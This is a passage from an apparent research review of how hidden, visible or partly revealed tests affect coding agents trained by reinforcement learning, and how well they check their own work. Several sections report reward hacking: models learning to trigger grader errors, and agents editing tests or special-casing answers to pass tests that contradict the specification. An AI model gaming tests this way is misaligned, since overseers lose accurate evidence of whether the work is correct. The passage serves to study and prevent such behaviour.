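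A persistent error in a hidden test can reverse the benefit of careful testing. Suppose the test wrongly expects 0 for "1h30x", where the specification calls for a `ValueError`. The careless first draft, which returns 0 for any text it doesn't recognise, would pass. An agent that checked the specification and fixed the draft would fail. The factor 1 − α − β no longer applies, because the error rate depends on how the agent works. In the numerical example, if β rose from 0.20 to 0.35 only for rollouts in which the agent tests its code, their expected reward would be 0.485, compared with 0.52 for the others. Training would then discourage self-testing even though it still produced more correct solutions.

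A persistent grading error does more harm when the model can learn a general way to exploit it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with graders built to make consistent mistakes. When the grader rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect grader. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off below that. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models wrote code with invented output, and accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", against 85.6% with a perfect grader. The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, because the models could learn to trigger the error more often.

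Natural faults in test suites may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) distinguishes injected errors from false acceptances that are already present in a deployed suite and persist on particular tasks. In one training experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise, leaky tests for short Python problems inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems. The false acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps. An isolated fault also has little chance to do harm in a run that trains on each task about once, like Mehta and colleagues'. A fault that recurs across many tasks, such as tests that never check invalid input, is a greater danger.

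Studies, mostly in maths, also find limits to how many wrong reference answers training can tolerate. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), replacing up to 30% of the correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer left most results close to those from training on correct answers. Above 30%, the effect varied sharply between models and subjects. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested five improved algorithms with 50% wrong labels and found none better than plain GRPO.

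One of those five was a correction that Cai and colleagues had designed for noisy graders. Dividing the reward by 1 − α − β, where α and β are the grader's known error rates, has no effect because standardising within the group cancels the rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after that step. In one maths experiment where errors depended on the answer's format, uncorrected training lowered the average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. However, these corrections use average error rates, so they cannot identify which test is wrong.

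### The same fault, hidden or visible

Hiding a test only changes whether the agent can adapt to faults the test already has, as these variants of the duration task show.

| The grading tests | If hidden | If visible |
|---|---|---|
| Require an error message that the specification omits | They reject correct parsers that use another message | The agent copies the message and passes |
| Expect 0 for "1h30x", against the specification | They reject correct parsers | The agent can return 0, so a wrong parser passes |
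| Never check spaces | They accept parsers that fail on spaces | They accept the same parsers, and the agent has less reason to check spaces |
| Match the specification | They reject parsers that miss what they cover | They also accept a parser that hard-codes the four answers |

Hiding the tests therefore raises β when they require something the specification omits, while showing them raises α because the agent can fit its code to them. In the first row, the designer can fix the problem by adding the error message to the specification, without showing the agent any tests. In the second row, showing the test would raise the pass rate only by rewarding wrong parsers.

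If hiding the tests gave α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, and showing them gave α = 0.20 and β = 0.05, the factor would be 0.75 in both cases. Results from Rad and colleagues and from Egashira and colleagues suggest that hiding the tests would be safer, because false acceptances did more harm and models could learn to exploit them.

Fitting code to visible tests does not always succeed, however. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models used an automated review to check training rollouts for suspect behaviour. The review flagged overfitting to visible tests in 30% of rollouts, and those rollouts passed 52% of the time, compared with an average of 60%. Agents may overfit mainly when they are already struggling, so the difference does not show that overfitting lowered their chances of passing.

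### Partial credit and the regression gate

Partial credit addresses sparsity by ranking incomplete solutions. With *F*<sub>j</sub> for the result of each of the *N* checks of the requested behaviour, Mehta and colleagues' reward is

*R* = (1/*N*) · Σ *F*<sub>j</sub> if every pass-to-pass test passes, and *R* = 0 otherwise.

Near-misses are common enough for partial credit to matter. Before training, the median failed attempt by Mehta and colleagues' model on the DeepSWE benchmark passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. An all-or-nothing reward would score that attempt the same as an empty patch. With partial credit, an agent whose own test catches one more missed requirement can earn a higher reward even if its solution is still incomplete.

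Partial credit also limits the damage from some faulty tests. If one of four tests rejects every solution, an all-or-nothing reward gives every rollout zero, and the task provides no training signal. With partial credit, the faulty test lowers every rollout's reward by the same quarter. That difference disappears when the trainer subtracts the mean and standardises, so the other three tests alone determine the ranking. This protection fails if a few rollouts pass the faulty test by luck.

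Partial credit also distorts the training signal. Tests don't divide evenly among requirements, and in one of Mehta and colleagues' examples, overlooking one requirement caused 16 of 137 tests to fail. Standardising exaggerates small differences. If seven rollouts score 0.50 and one scores 0.75, the last gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only complete solution in the group.

The gate on regressions keeps an agent from gaining reward by breaking one existing test to pass two new ones, as it could if the reward were the share of all tests passed, old and new. The gate makes the reward sparser again, but perhaps not by much, since 84% of the failed DeepSWE attempts broke no existing test. The gate's main weakness is its sensitivity to unreliable tests. With 51 pass-to-pass tests that each fail by chance 0.5% of the time, about 23% of otherwise good solutions would score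 zero. An all-or-nothing reward has the same problem.

### Choosing tasks and delaying the hiding

Another way to reduce sparsity is to train on tasks of medium difficulty. Du and colleagues select tasks partly by how hard they are for the current model. If all pass rates lie between 0.2 and 0.8, at most 17% of groups of eight rollouts are uninformative under an all-or-nothing reward. The pass rates must be measured with the tests hidden, since a task that looks manageable with visible tests may be nearly impossible without them.

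Difficulty is a poor guide to quality. A task with a pass rate of 0.05 has a 66% chance of producing no success in eight attempts, so a small trial cannot distinguish a hard task from an impossible one. *The Verification Horizon* found a much larger share of low-quality tasks among those its model never solved. Dropping unsolved tasks therefore removes many faulty ones, but also some hard, valid ones. It can also leave in tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions. If a model never solves a task correctly but the tests accept 30% of its attempts, the measured pass rate is 30% and the task looks ideally difficult.

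The Qwen developers therefore also filter tasks directly for quality. A separate agent reads the instruction, explores the repository and judges whether the tests match what the task asks for. In its best configuration, the agent recognised 87% of the tasks that human annotators considered well matched, and the annotators agreed with 76% of its well-matched judgements. Reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. This is some of the most relevant evidence on noise in agent training, since most of the measurements above come from models that answer in a single attempt, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that training studies of agentic verification do not yet exist.

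A designer could also start with visible tests and hide them once the agent has improved. On the hard task, training would then begin at a pass rate of 0.20, where most groups are informative. But while the tests are visible, the reward favours reading and satisfying them. The agent might learn to open the test file first and write fewer checks of its own, leaving reinforcement learning less self-testing to build on once the tests are hidden.

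A model can also keep habits it learned from a flawed reward after the reward is corrected. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, as Gupta and Joshi summarise them, switching to a correct grader every ten steps meant that learning that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required a correct grader every two steps. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger. It may be safer to hide the tests from the start on tasks the agent can often solve without them, where hiding them loses little signal, and add harder tasks as the agent's own testing improves.

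## Training runs with hidden graders

The most detailed evidence on training with a hidden grader comes from a run that Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI published in October 2026. Their model improved on all six benchmarks they tried, and on the newly solved tasks they examined, it tested different things than it had before training. But they didn't train a comparison model with visible tests, so their results can't show that hiding the tests caused the change. Other researchers have rewarded models directly for the quality of their tests.

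### The Surge AI run

Mehta and colleagues started from Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and trained it on 1,700 expert-built tasks. In 1,000 of these, the agent changes an existing repository, and hidden fail-to-pass tests grade the change. In the other 700, the agent must produce a specified result from the command line in a prepared environment. Hidden verifiers then score the environment's final state against a list of criteria.

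The model trained on the repository tasks first and then the terminal tasks, going through the full set about once. It learned only from the reward, with no supervised stage in which it imitated successful examples. The reward was the fraction of checks passed, with the gate on regressions. Mehta and colleagues decided in advance to report the final version of the model and tuned no settings on the benchmarks.

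SWE-Bench Pro requires fixes that span several files. DeepSWE requires new features, and its reference solutions add 668 lines on average. The Terminal-Bench versions contain hard command-line tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) requires complete systems that take hours to build, such as a clone of the chat program Slack.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in points (95% interval) |
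|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 439 (60.1%) | 474 (64.8%) | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 35 (31.0%) | 49 (43.4%) | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 60 (67.4%) | 73 (82.0%) | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1 (1.4%) | 8 of 66 (12.1%) | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0 (0%) | 5 (7.6%) | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 1 (5.0%) | 5 (25.0%) | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

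The "before" scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are publicly reported results for the same model and harness (the program that gives the model its tools and prompts). The others come from Mehta and colleagues' own runs. Their DeepSWE run of the original model solved only 30 tasks, and using that result as the baseline would make the gain 16.9 points. On Terminal-Bench 3, eight of the trained model's runs failed for technical reasons and are excluded from its score. Counting them as failures would lower the score to 10.8%.

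Three of the six intervals include zero, and each of the trained model's scores comes from a single run, so the case for a real improvement depends on the benchmarks taken together. Mehta and colleagues pooled five of them, leaving out Terminal-Bench 3 because version 4 is a revision of it, and estimated a gain of 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. They found no overlap between the training tasks and the benchmarks, and four of the six benchmarks appeared after they had collected the training data. The model also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, the two benchmarks with a harness it had never trained in.

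The trained model also took fewer steps. Across solved and failed tasks, the median fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. Longer runs with more rounds of testing therefore do not explain the gains on those two benchmarks, although a single step can be anything from a short command to a long test script.

### What the model tested before and after

To see what had changed, Mehta and colleagues read runs by the original and trained models on the same tasks, including their reasoning, commands and tests. They focused on tasks that only the trained model solved. Both models tested often but chose different things to test.

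One task was to implement default parameter values in function definitions. The specification required support for both anonymous functions, such as `func (a = 1)`, and named ones, such as `func f(a = 1)`. The original model's code could not handle a name between `func` and the opening parenthesis. The model tested only the anonymous form, so its tests could not reveal the bug, and the submission failed both hidden test suites.

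The trained model began with the named example from the specification. It then tried anonymous functions, parameter lists spread over several lines and functions called as soon as they are defined, among other variants. It drew these cases from the requirement, and its own code could have failed them. In the earlier formula, a shift to such tests raises *s*, the chance that a self-written test fails on a wrong patch.

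The trained model also found better sources of correct answers. One task asked for a two-dimensional spectral solver, a program that solves differential equations by combining simple functions such as waves. The reference functions were missing from the agent's environment. The original model decided that the problem was effectively one-dimensional, wrote a one-dimensional solver and checked it against data it had built on the same assumption, so the check could not reveal the mistake.

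The trained model used the method of manufactured solutions, which starts from an answer and works back to the problem. For example, suppose the solver has to find *u* from *g* in the equation

∂²*u*/∂*x*² + ∂²*u*/∂*y*² = *g*.

The tester picks *u* = sin *x* · sin *y* and differentiates it to get *g* = −2 sin *x* · sin *y*. Given *g*, the solver should return *u*. A solver that ignored the *y* term would return twice the right answer. That faulty solver would have passed if the tester had picked *u* = sin *x*, which does not vary with *y*. In the actual task, the trained model's check exposed an instability in its solver before the model submitted its work.

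One SWE-Marathon task was to write a decompressor for Zstandard, a common compression format, in an environment without the standard Zstandard program. The trained model first wrote a compressor, which let it compress files of its own and check that the decompressor restored them. In a hardware-design task, it wrote an emulator in Python and compared the hardware's behaviour with the emulator's, instruction by instruction.

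Some of these references are more independent of the code they check than others. In a manufactured solution, the mathematics determines the right answer. But the same model wrote the compressor, the emulator and the code under test, so they can all contain the same mistakes. If the model made the same error about the Zstandard format in both the compressor and the decompressor, every file would come back unchanged from the round trip, but the decompressor could still fail on files made by the standard program.

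Some of the changes had less to do with testing. In a task with 20 listed requirements, the original model built nearly the whole feature but defined two functions in the wrong place, so the hidden tests that called them failed. The trained model put them where the specification said. In another task, the agent had to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded while preserving their visible elements. The original model stopped the shifting partly by deleting two components. Before editing, the trained model noted what had to remain, and it kept both components.

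### Other explanations for the change

The choice of tasks may exaggerate the contrast. If one run fails a task and another passes it, the successful run will often contain the better test, even if the same model produced both. If an unchanged model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 borderline tasks and attempts them all twice, the second run will solve about ten that the first failed. A reader comparing only those ten pairs might conclude that the model had become more careful.

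Luck alone is unlikely to explain the pooled gain, but it could explain some of the pairs. A fairer comparison would also include tasks that only the original model solved and a random sample of the remaining tasks, and whoever read the runs would not know which model produced each one. Mehta and colleagues do not count how often each kind of test appeared before and after training.

The run also cannot separate the effect of hidden tests from the effects of the other task features, because all of them were present throughout training. Mehta and colleagues attribute the broader choice of test cases to the hidden grader, the independent references to the lack of a reference solution, the more complete solutions to the detailed requirements, and the protection of existing behaviour to the regression gate. These explanations are plausible, but a specification that lists every edge case could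 encourage better tests even if the agent could read the grader.

Mehta and colleagues say that hidden graders and missing reference solutions are common in coding environments, and that itemised requirements and gated partial credit distinguish their tasks. Moonshot AI may already have trained the original model against hidden tests. If so, the new run shows more about what better specifications and rewards add to a hidden grader than about the effect of hiding it.

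Some of the improvement may not depend on training with coding tasks. Mehta and colleagues cite their group's earlier work, in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised another model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. That 5.8-point gain is slightly larger than the 4.7-point gain in the new run, though the earlier model started from a much lower score. A general habit of finishing work carefully could produce gains in both cases.

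The SWE-Marathon result is a weak test of self-checking in particular. *SWE-Marathon* gives agents visible feedback on most tasks and keeps stricter hidden checks for the final score, because very long tasks would otherwise need over-specific instructions. The trained model may have used the visible feedback better as well as written better checks of its own. It solved four more tasks out of 20, which makes it hard to separate these two effects.

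Surge AI also has a stake in the result, since the training tasks come from its own collections. The benchmarks are external, which limits how much this could affect the scores. It could have more effect on the analysis of the trajectories, because the researchers chose and interpreted the examples.

### The missing matched comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model on the same tasks both with visible tests and with hidden ones. Comparing separate training runs is a poor substitute because they usually differ in the model, the tasks and the reward. Similarly controlled comparisons do exist for models that have already been trained. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) keeps the task text, hidden grader, models, tools and budget fixed and varies only whether the agent can build and test its code before submitting.

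The closest training comparison varies what the agent sees after it fails. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,518 repository tasks. The agent makes its first attempt with the tests hidden and, if it fails, tries again from a clean copy of the repository. In one version of the training, the second attempt starts with the failed patch and the grader's output, including error messages and failed tests. In the other, the agent gets only the original issue again.

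Tao and colleagues ran a similar comparison while training the repair agent in ExecCritic, the system that separates writing tests from fixing code. One version received no test feedback during training. In the others, the agent saw the output of one official fail-to-pass test after each attempt, but not the test itself, and could then revise its patch.

| Training | Solved at first attempt | Solved after feedback |
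|---|---|---|
| Liufu and colleagues, no failure information | 40.4% | 47.9% |
| Liufu and colleagues, failed patch and grader output | 41.7% | 52.8% |
| Tao and colleagues, no test feedback | 68.7% | 70.3% |
| Tao and colleagues, test feedback | 66.4% | 71.4% |
| Tao and colleagues, test feedback and a bonus for solving at once | 68.3% | 72.6% |

All the scores are for SWE-bench Verified. Within each study, every trained agent received the same kind of feedback during evaluation. Liufu and colleagues allowed one retry with the official grader's output, while Tao and colleagues used the output of generated tests.

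In both studies, agents that had seen grader output in training made better use of feedback later. Training with a fully hidden grader does not seem to teach this skill. Liufu and colleagues also trained an agent in the ordinary way, without retries. After a failure, it solved 15.7% of the remaining tasks when it received the failed patch and the grader's output, but 18.6% when it started again without them. The agent trained on failure information solved 19.0% when it received them and 17.0% when it started again.

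If the argument for hiding tests is right, an agent that can rely on the grader will check its own work less, and its first attempts should suffer. First-attempt scores show little sign of this as long as the reward still favours solving the task on the first attempt. Liufu and colleagues score each attempt separately, so a failed first attempt gets no credit for a later success. Tao and colleagues give a bonus of 1.5 for solving the task on the first attempt and 1.0 for solving it after revision.

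When that incentive was missing, first attempts were slightly worse. Tao and colleagues' agent scored 66.4% without the bonus, against 68.3% with it. Liufu and colleagues' agent scored 41.4% on first attempts when a successful retry also earned credit for the failed first attempt, against 43.2% with separate rewards. This fits the argument, because an agent that loses nothing by waiting for the grader has less reason to check its work. But less careful coding could also explain the lower scores, since neither study reports how many tests the agents wrote before their first submission or what those tests covered.

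The differences are also small. On 500 tasks, 1.8 points is nine tasks, and that comparison used only one evaluation run. The other scores are averages of three evaluation runs, which do not show how much results would vary if training were repeated. Liufu and colleagues also chose their reported model partly by its performance on 100 of the 500 benchmark tasks.

A matched comparison of visible and hidden tests could also easily miss a real difference of two points. With 731 tasks, the interval around Mehta and colleagues' SWE-Bench Pro gain extends about five points either way. Running each model's self-written tests against a fixed set of wrong patches would be more informative.

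### ExecCritic and a separate test writer

A trainer can also reward the tests directly. In ExecCritic, Tao and colleagues trained one copy of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write tests and another to repair code. The test agent sees the issue and the original code, then submits a test and the command that runs it. The test must fail on the original code, and the agent has up to five attempts.

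During training, the system also runs the test on the reference solution and on up to eight candidate patches already labelled correct or incorrect using the official tests. The agent does not see these results, but they determine its reward. If the reference solution fails the test, the reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward depends on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct patches that pass the test and the share of incorrect patches that fail it.

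In the duration task, suppose the trainer has four correct parsers and four wrong ones.

| Cases in the test | Correct parsers accepted | Wrong parsers rejected | Balanced accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1h30m" | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.625 | 0.2 |
| "1h30m" and "90s" | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| All four cases | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

All three tests fail on the original code and pass on the reference solution. The reward depends on what each test catches, so the agent gains by covering more of the specification. A test that wrongly expected "75s" to raise an error would fail on the reference solution and earn zero. The agent loses 0.2 if it submits no valid test, and the reward for a successful test is halved if the agent took over eight turns more than the shortest attempt in the group.

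The test agent first imitated 5,000 examples from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and then trained for 200 steps with reinforcement learning. Before training, 22.2% of its tests on SWE-bench Verified failed on the original code and passed on the reference solution. Imitation raised this to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%. Doubling the imitation examples to 10,000 brought no further gain, so the agent learned something from reinforcement learning that it did not learn from more examples. On the same measure, OpenAI's Codex-5.3 scored 61.0% and GPT-5.6-sol scored 87.8%.

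The gain from reinforcement learning depended heavily on the examples the agent first imitated. When Tao and colleagues used examples from GPT-5.6-sol with the reasoning left out, imitation brought the agent to 35.4%, but reinforcement learning then added less than one point. The two sets of examples differed in both the teacher and the visible reasoning, so the cause is unclear. After training only on Python, the agent had uneven success in other programming languages, solving 66.7% of Rust tasks, 58.3% of C++ tasks, 26.1% of C tasks and 2.4% of Java tasks.

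Better tests led to more successful repairs.

| Source of the test | Original repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| One official test | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained test agent lowered the original repair agent's score by 3.9 points, while tests from the trained test agent raised it by 2.9. The untrained agent's tests hurt the trained repair agent nearly as much, so skill at repair gave it little protection from bad tests. With both agents trained, the score was 11.4 points above the original 61.2%, but 7.1 of those points came from training the repair agent and appeared even without a test. The full system also uses more computation than a single attempt, and Tao and colleagues did not compare it with other ways of using the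 same amount.

### CURE and a model that learns both jobs

An earlier method, CURE, used a single model to write both solutions and tests. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained this model on 4,500 short programming-contest problems. For each problem, the model writes 16 solutions and, separately, 16 tests. The trainer runs every solution against every generated test and against the problem's existing tests. The method needs no reference solutions, but it does need the existing tests as ground truth.

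Each solution earns a point for every existing test it passes, and a solution that passes them all counts as correct. A generated test that accepts every correct solution earns a point for each wrong solution it rejects. A generated test that rejects any correct solution loses a point for each wrong solution it accepts.

This reward approximates how well the tests separate right solutions from wrong ones. Let *u* be the chance that a generated test is correct, *a* the chance that a wrong solution passes a correct test and *b* the chance that a wrong solution passes an incorrect test. Wang and colleagues assume that correct solutions pass every correct test and fail every incorrect one. On average, each test then gives a correct solution an advantage over a wrong one of

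μ = *u*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *u*)*b*.

Choosing the solution that passes the most generated tests becomes more reliable as the number of tests grows, provided μ is positive. A simpler reward, based only on whether a test accepted all the correct solutions, left *a* at 42.2% and *b* at 14.7% because it encouraged tests that were too easy to pass. The full reward reduced them to 36.5% and 9.1%. If 80% of tests were correct under both rewards, μ would be 0.43 with the simpler reward and 0.49 with the full one.

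Averaged over models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, CURE raised the share of correct tests by 37.8 percentage points and the share of problems solved in one attempt by 5.3 points. The gain in problems solved was 9.0 points when the model wrote 16 solutions and chose among them with 16 of its own tests, so part of the benefit appeared only with this selection step.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model with the reward for solutions alone, and its tests did not become more accurate. This shows that learning to write better code does not automatically improve a model's tests. However, the model wrote each solution without running any tests of its own, so better tests could not have earned it more reward. Training therefore lacked the pressure that a hidden grader is meant to create, and the result is not evidence against relying on one to improve testing.

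### What direct reward gains

Mohsin and colleagues' experiment is still the clearest comparison of direct and indirect reward. Rewarding only correct patches improved the rejection of wrong patches about a third as much as rewarding both correct patches and tests. ExecCritic and CURE help explain the difference. Both reward the test itself, whereas a reward for the final patch also depends on whether the agent found the fault, fixed it and acted on the test's result.

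Rewarding tests directly can also provide a signal on tasks too hard for the agent to solve. Even if every attempt at a repair fails, the trainer can reward a test that fails on the original code and passes on the reference solution. The trainer can also run each test on wrong patches from many attempts, and so reward a test case that catches a mistake the agent did not make in the current attempt.

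However, direct reward requires more material. Tao and colleagues need a reference solution and labelled patches for every task, and Wang and colleagues need trusted tests to label the solutions. Errors in the official tests would carry over into those labels. For example, if an official test required an error message that isn't in the specification, it could wrongly reject a correct parser, and a good self-written test could lose reward for accepting that parser.

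Direct reward also covers only part of what an agent must do to check its own work. In ExecCritic, the test agent has no patch of its own, and a fixed procedure decides when to run the test. An agent working alone has to notice that a check is needed, choose one and decide whether to trust the result. A reward for the final patch applies to all of these decisions. It can also reward checks that don't fit ExecCritic's format, such as the manufactured solution for the spectral solver or the compressor written to test a decompressor.

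## Experiments that show, hide or partly reveal the tests

Without a matched training run, the best-controlled evidence on test access comes from experiments on models that have already been trained. Researchers give a model the same tasks while varying which tests it can read or how much they tell it about its results. These experiments show how access affects an agent's scores, cheating and recovery from mistakes, but they don't change the model's parameters.

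### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong and colleagues measured cheating with tests that agents could not pass honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests so that they contradicted the specification. One version changes a single expected result. In the duration task, for example, the test for "90s" might expect 91 instead of 90. The other version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one, so the same call has to return both 90 and 91. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

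For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the reference solution and on the unchanged code, and discarded any task where either one passed, which left 349. They had no reference solutions for the 103 LiveCodeBench problems, so they could not check those in the same way.

The agents had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test was flawed. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated far less on the contest problems, passing 2.9% of those with one changed result. All eight models tested date from 2025, so these rates are for an earlier generation of agents.

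The models also cheated in different ways. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 also used stored answers, rewritten comparison operators and records of earlier calls. Write-protecting the test files prevents the edits but not these other methods.

### Hiding the tests or making them read-only

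Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access on the SWE-bench tasks.

| Access | Cheating on the altered tasks | Score on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write | Frequent | High |
| Read-only | Lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | About as high |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

The near-zero rate is largely a result of the design, since an agent that cannot see that the test for "90s" expects 91 has no reason to return 91. Hiding the tests removes the opportunity to fit code to a bad test, but the result doesn't show whether the agent would take a different opportunity to cheat. The low rate does suggest that these agents rarely tried tricks that work without seeing the tests, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything. Most of the few passes with hidden tests seemed to come from solutions general enough to handle unexpected tests, so even those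 may not have been deliberate cheating.

The lower score on the original, unaltered tasks is harder to interpret because visible tests can raise an agent's score in three ways. The agent can find and repair real mistakes, copy details that the specification omits, or write code that fits only the tested cases. Zhong and colleagues manually examined some passes on these tasks that a monitoring model had flagged, and most of them were cheating. Some of the score lost by hiding the tests therefore probably came from cheating, but the experiment does not show how much.

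Feedback also affected both passing and cheating. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Whether the extra passes justify the extra cheating depends on how often tests are faulty. If 100 of 1,000 tasks had contradictory tests, feedback would add about 27 passes on the sound tasks and 5 violations on the faulty ones. Some of those 27 passes might also come from special-casing the tests rather than solving the task.

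Instructions could affect cheating as much as access to the tests does. On the contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent stop and ask for human help on those tasks lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. These large changes required no training, so a difference between agents with visible and hidden tests could also be a response to the situation rather than a lasting habit.

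### Twenty requests without a verdict

Cuadron and Gupta tested ten models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with the grader fully hidden. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests built from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request comes from a stretch of development in which the developers changed both the code and its tests. A language model wrote each request's specification from the new tests without seeing the developers' solution. Models from three families then checked that the specification gave enough information to pass the tests.

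The agent works through a chain one request at a time. Each request starts a new conversation, but the code carries over, including any mistakes. After every submission, a grader in a separate container runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the result and does not know it is working through a chain. A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test that still applies.

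The models completed about 95% of individual requests when they worked from the developers' own code, where nothing earlier was broken. They completed only 51% of chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. In 39% of attempts, the agent passed every request at its own step and never broke a test that had passed.

Much of this fall is compounding. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of completing each request, it would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time. The observed 39% is close to that, so the low chain score alone doesn't show that earlier mistakes make later work harder.

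Cuadron and Gupta provide better evidence for that with a comparison on the same requests. They gave each of three models the request that followed one of its own undetected failures, starting either from the faulty code or from the developers' code at the same point.

| Model | Failed from the developers' code | Failed from the faulty code | Paired difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
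| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% | 8.7 (−2.2 to 20.4) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% | 15.0 (5.7 to 24.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% | 19.4 (12.4 to 27.2) |

These failures are only on the new request's own tests, so the old mistake does not automatically cause another failure. The interval for Claude Fable 5 includes zero, but the other two models clearly did worse on the faulty code. The damage came from undetected mistakes, since agent-written code that passed the hidden tests was nearly as good a base as human code, with an average difference of about one point.

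When agents weren't told whether they had passed the tests, only 27% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain ever passed again. Those that did usually passed within one or two requests.

### Passing local tests and failing hidden ones

The agents ran a test command in 97% of requests, but 59% of the silent misses (submissions that failed hidden tests) came after a passing local run. Submissions that followed a passing local run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. These figures imply that submissions without a passing local run failed about 9% of the time, so passing locally made almost no difference.

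Based on these figures, a passing run was a poor indicator of whether mistakes remained. Testing may still have been useful. Nearly every submission involved some testing, so there was no comparable group of agents that did none, and the count leaves out mistakes that the agents caught and fixed before submitting.

Across 300 misses and 300 accepted submissions by five models, agents were no more likely to have run the project's existing test suite before an accepted submission than before a miss. In at least 43 of the misses, one of the tests that caused the submission to fail had already appeared in the agent's own output, and it was still failing when it last appeared before the agent submitted.

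Many failures broke work that the agent had already completed. In 44% of the first failures in a chain, the agent broke at least one test that had previously passed, and 85% of these regressions broke a test that an earlier request had introduced or changed. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three decorators (markers that attach extra behaviour to a function) to a command-line library. On the next request, in a new conversation, it found this code in the history, treated it as too recent to need preserving, and changed what two of the decorators did when used alone. It tested the new combined form and the visible suite passed, but the hidden tests from the earlier request failed.

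Some requests also failed because the hidden tests were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. A model that re-ran disputed failures attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests, about 17%, to this cause. These labels are uncertain, since two model judges in an earlier round chose the same detailed cause only 55% of the time. Another attempt or another model had passed 96% of the failed requests from a correct starting point, so few of the tests were impossible. However, an agent could still pass an overly strict test by happening to make the choice it required.

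### Asking another agent to review the work

A different agent might catch mistakes that an agent misses in its own work. Cuadron and Gupta collected 1,090 wrong implementations from the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told which model had written each one. Reviewers could write and run tests but could not see the hidden tests.

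The models correctly judged whether an implementation was right or wrong 53% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it still accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones.

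The sample was harder to review than ordinary code. Each wrong implementation had already passed its author's checks, so the obvious mistakes were gone before the reviewer began. Half of the submissions were also wrong, far more than an agent would normally produce. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well these models would find mistakes in a first draft.

The GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'. They began each review in a fresh environment, so memory of writing the code cannot explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that a model misreads the specification the same way when it writes the code and when it reviews it.

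### What one verdict is worth

Cuadron and Gupta then told agents only whether they had failed the grading tests. After a failed request, they sent the agent a message that "the repository does not satisfy the previous specification" and allowed it one repair round in a new conversation. The message included no test name, input or expected result. The agent then received the next request, whether or not the repair had worked.

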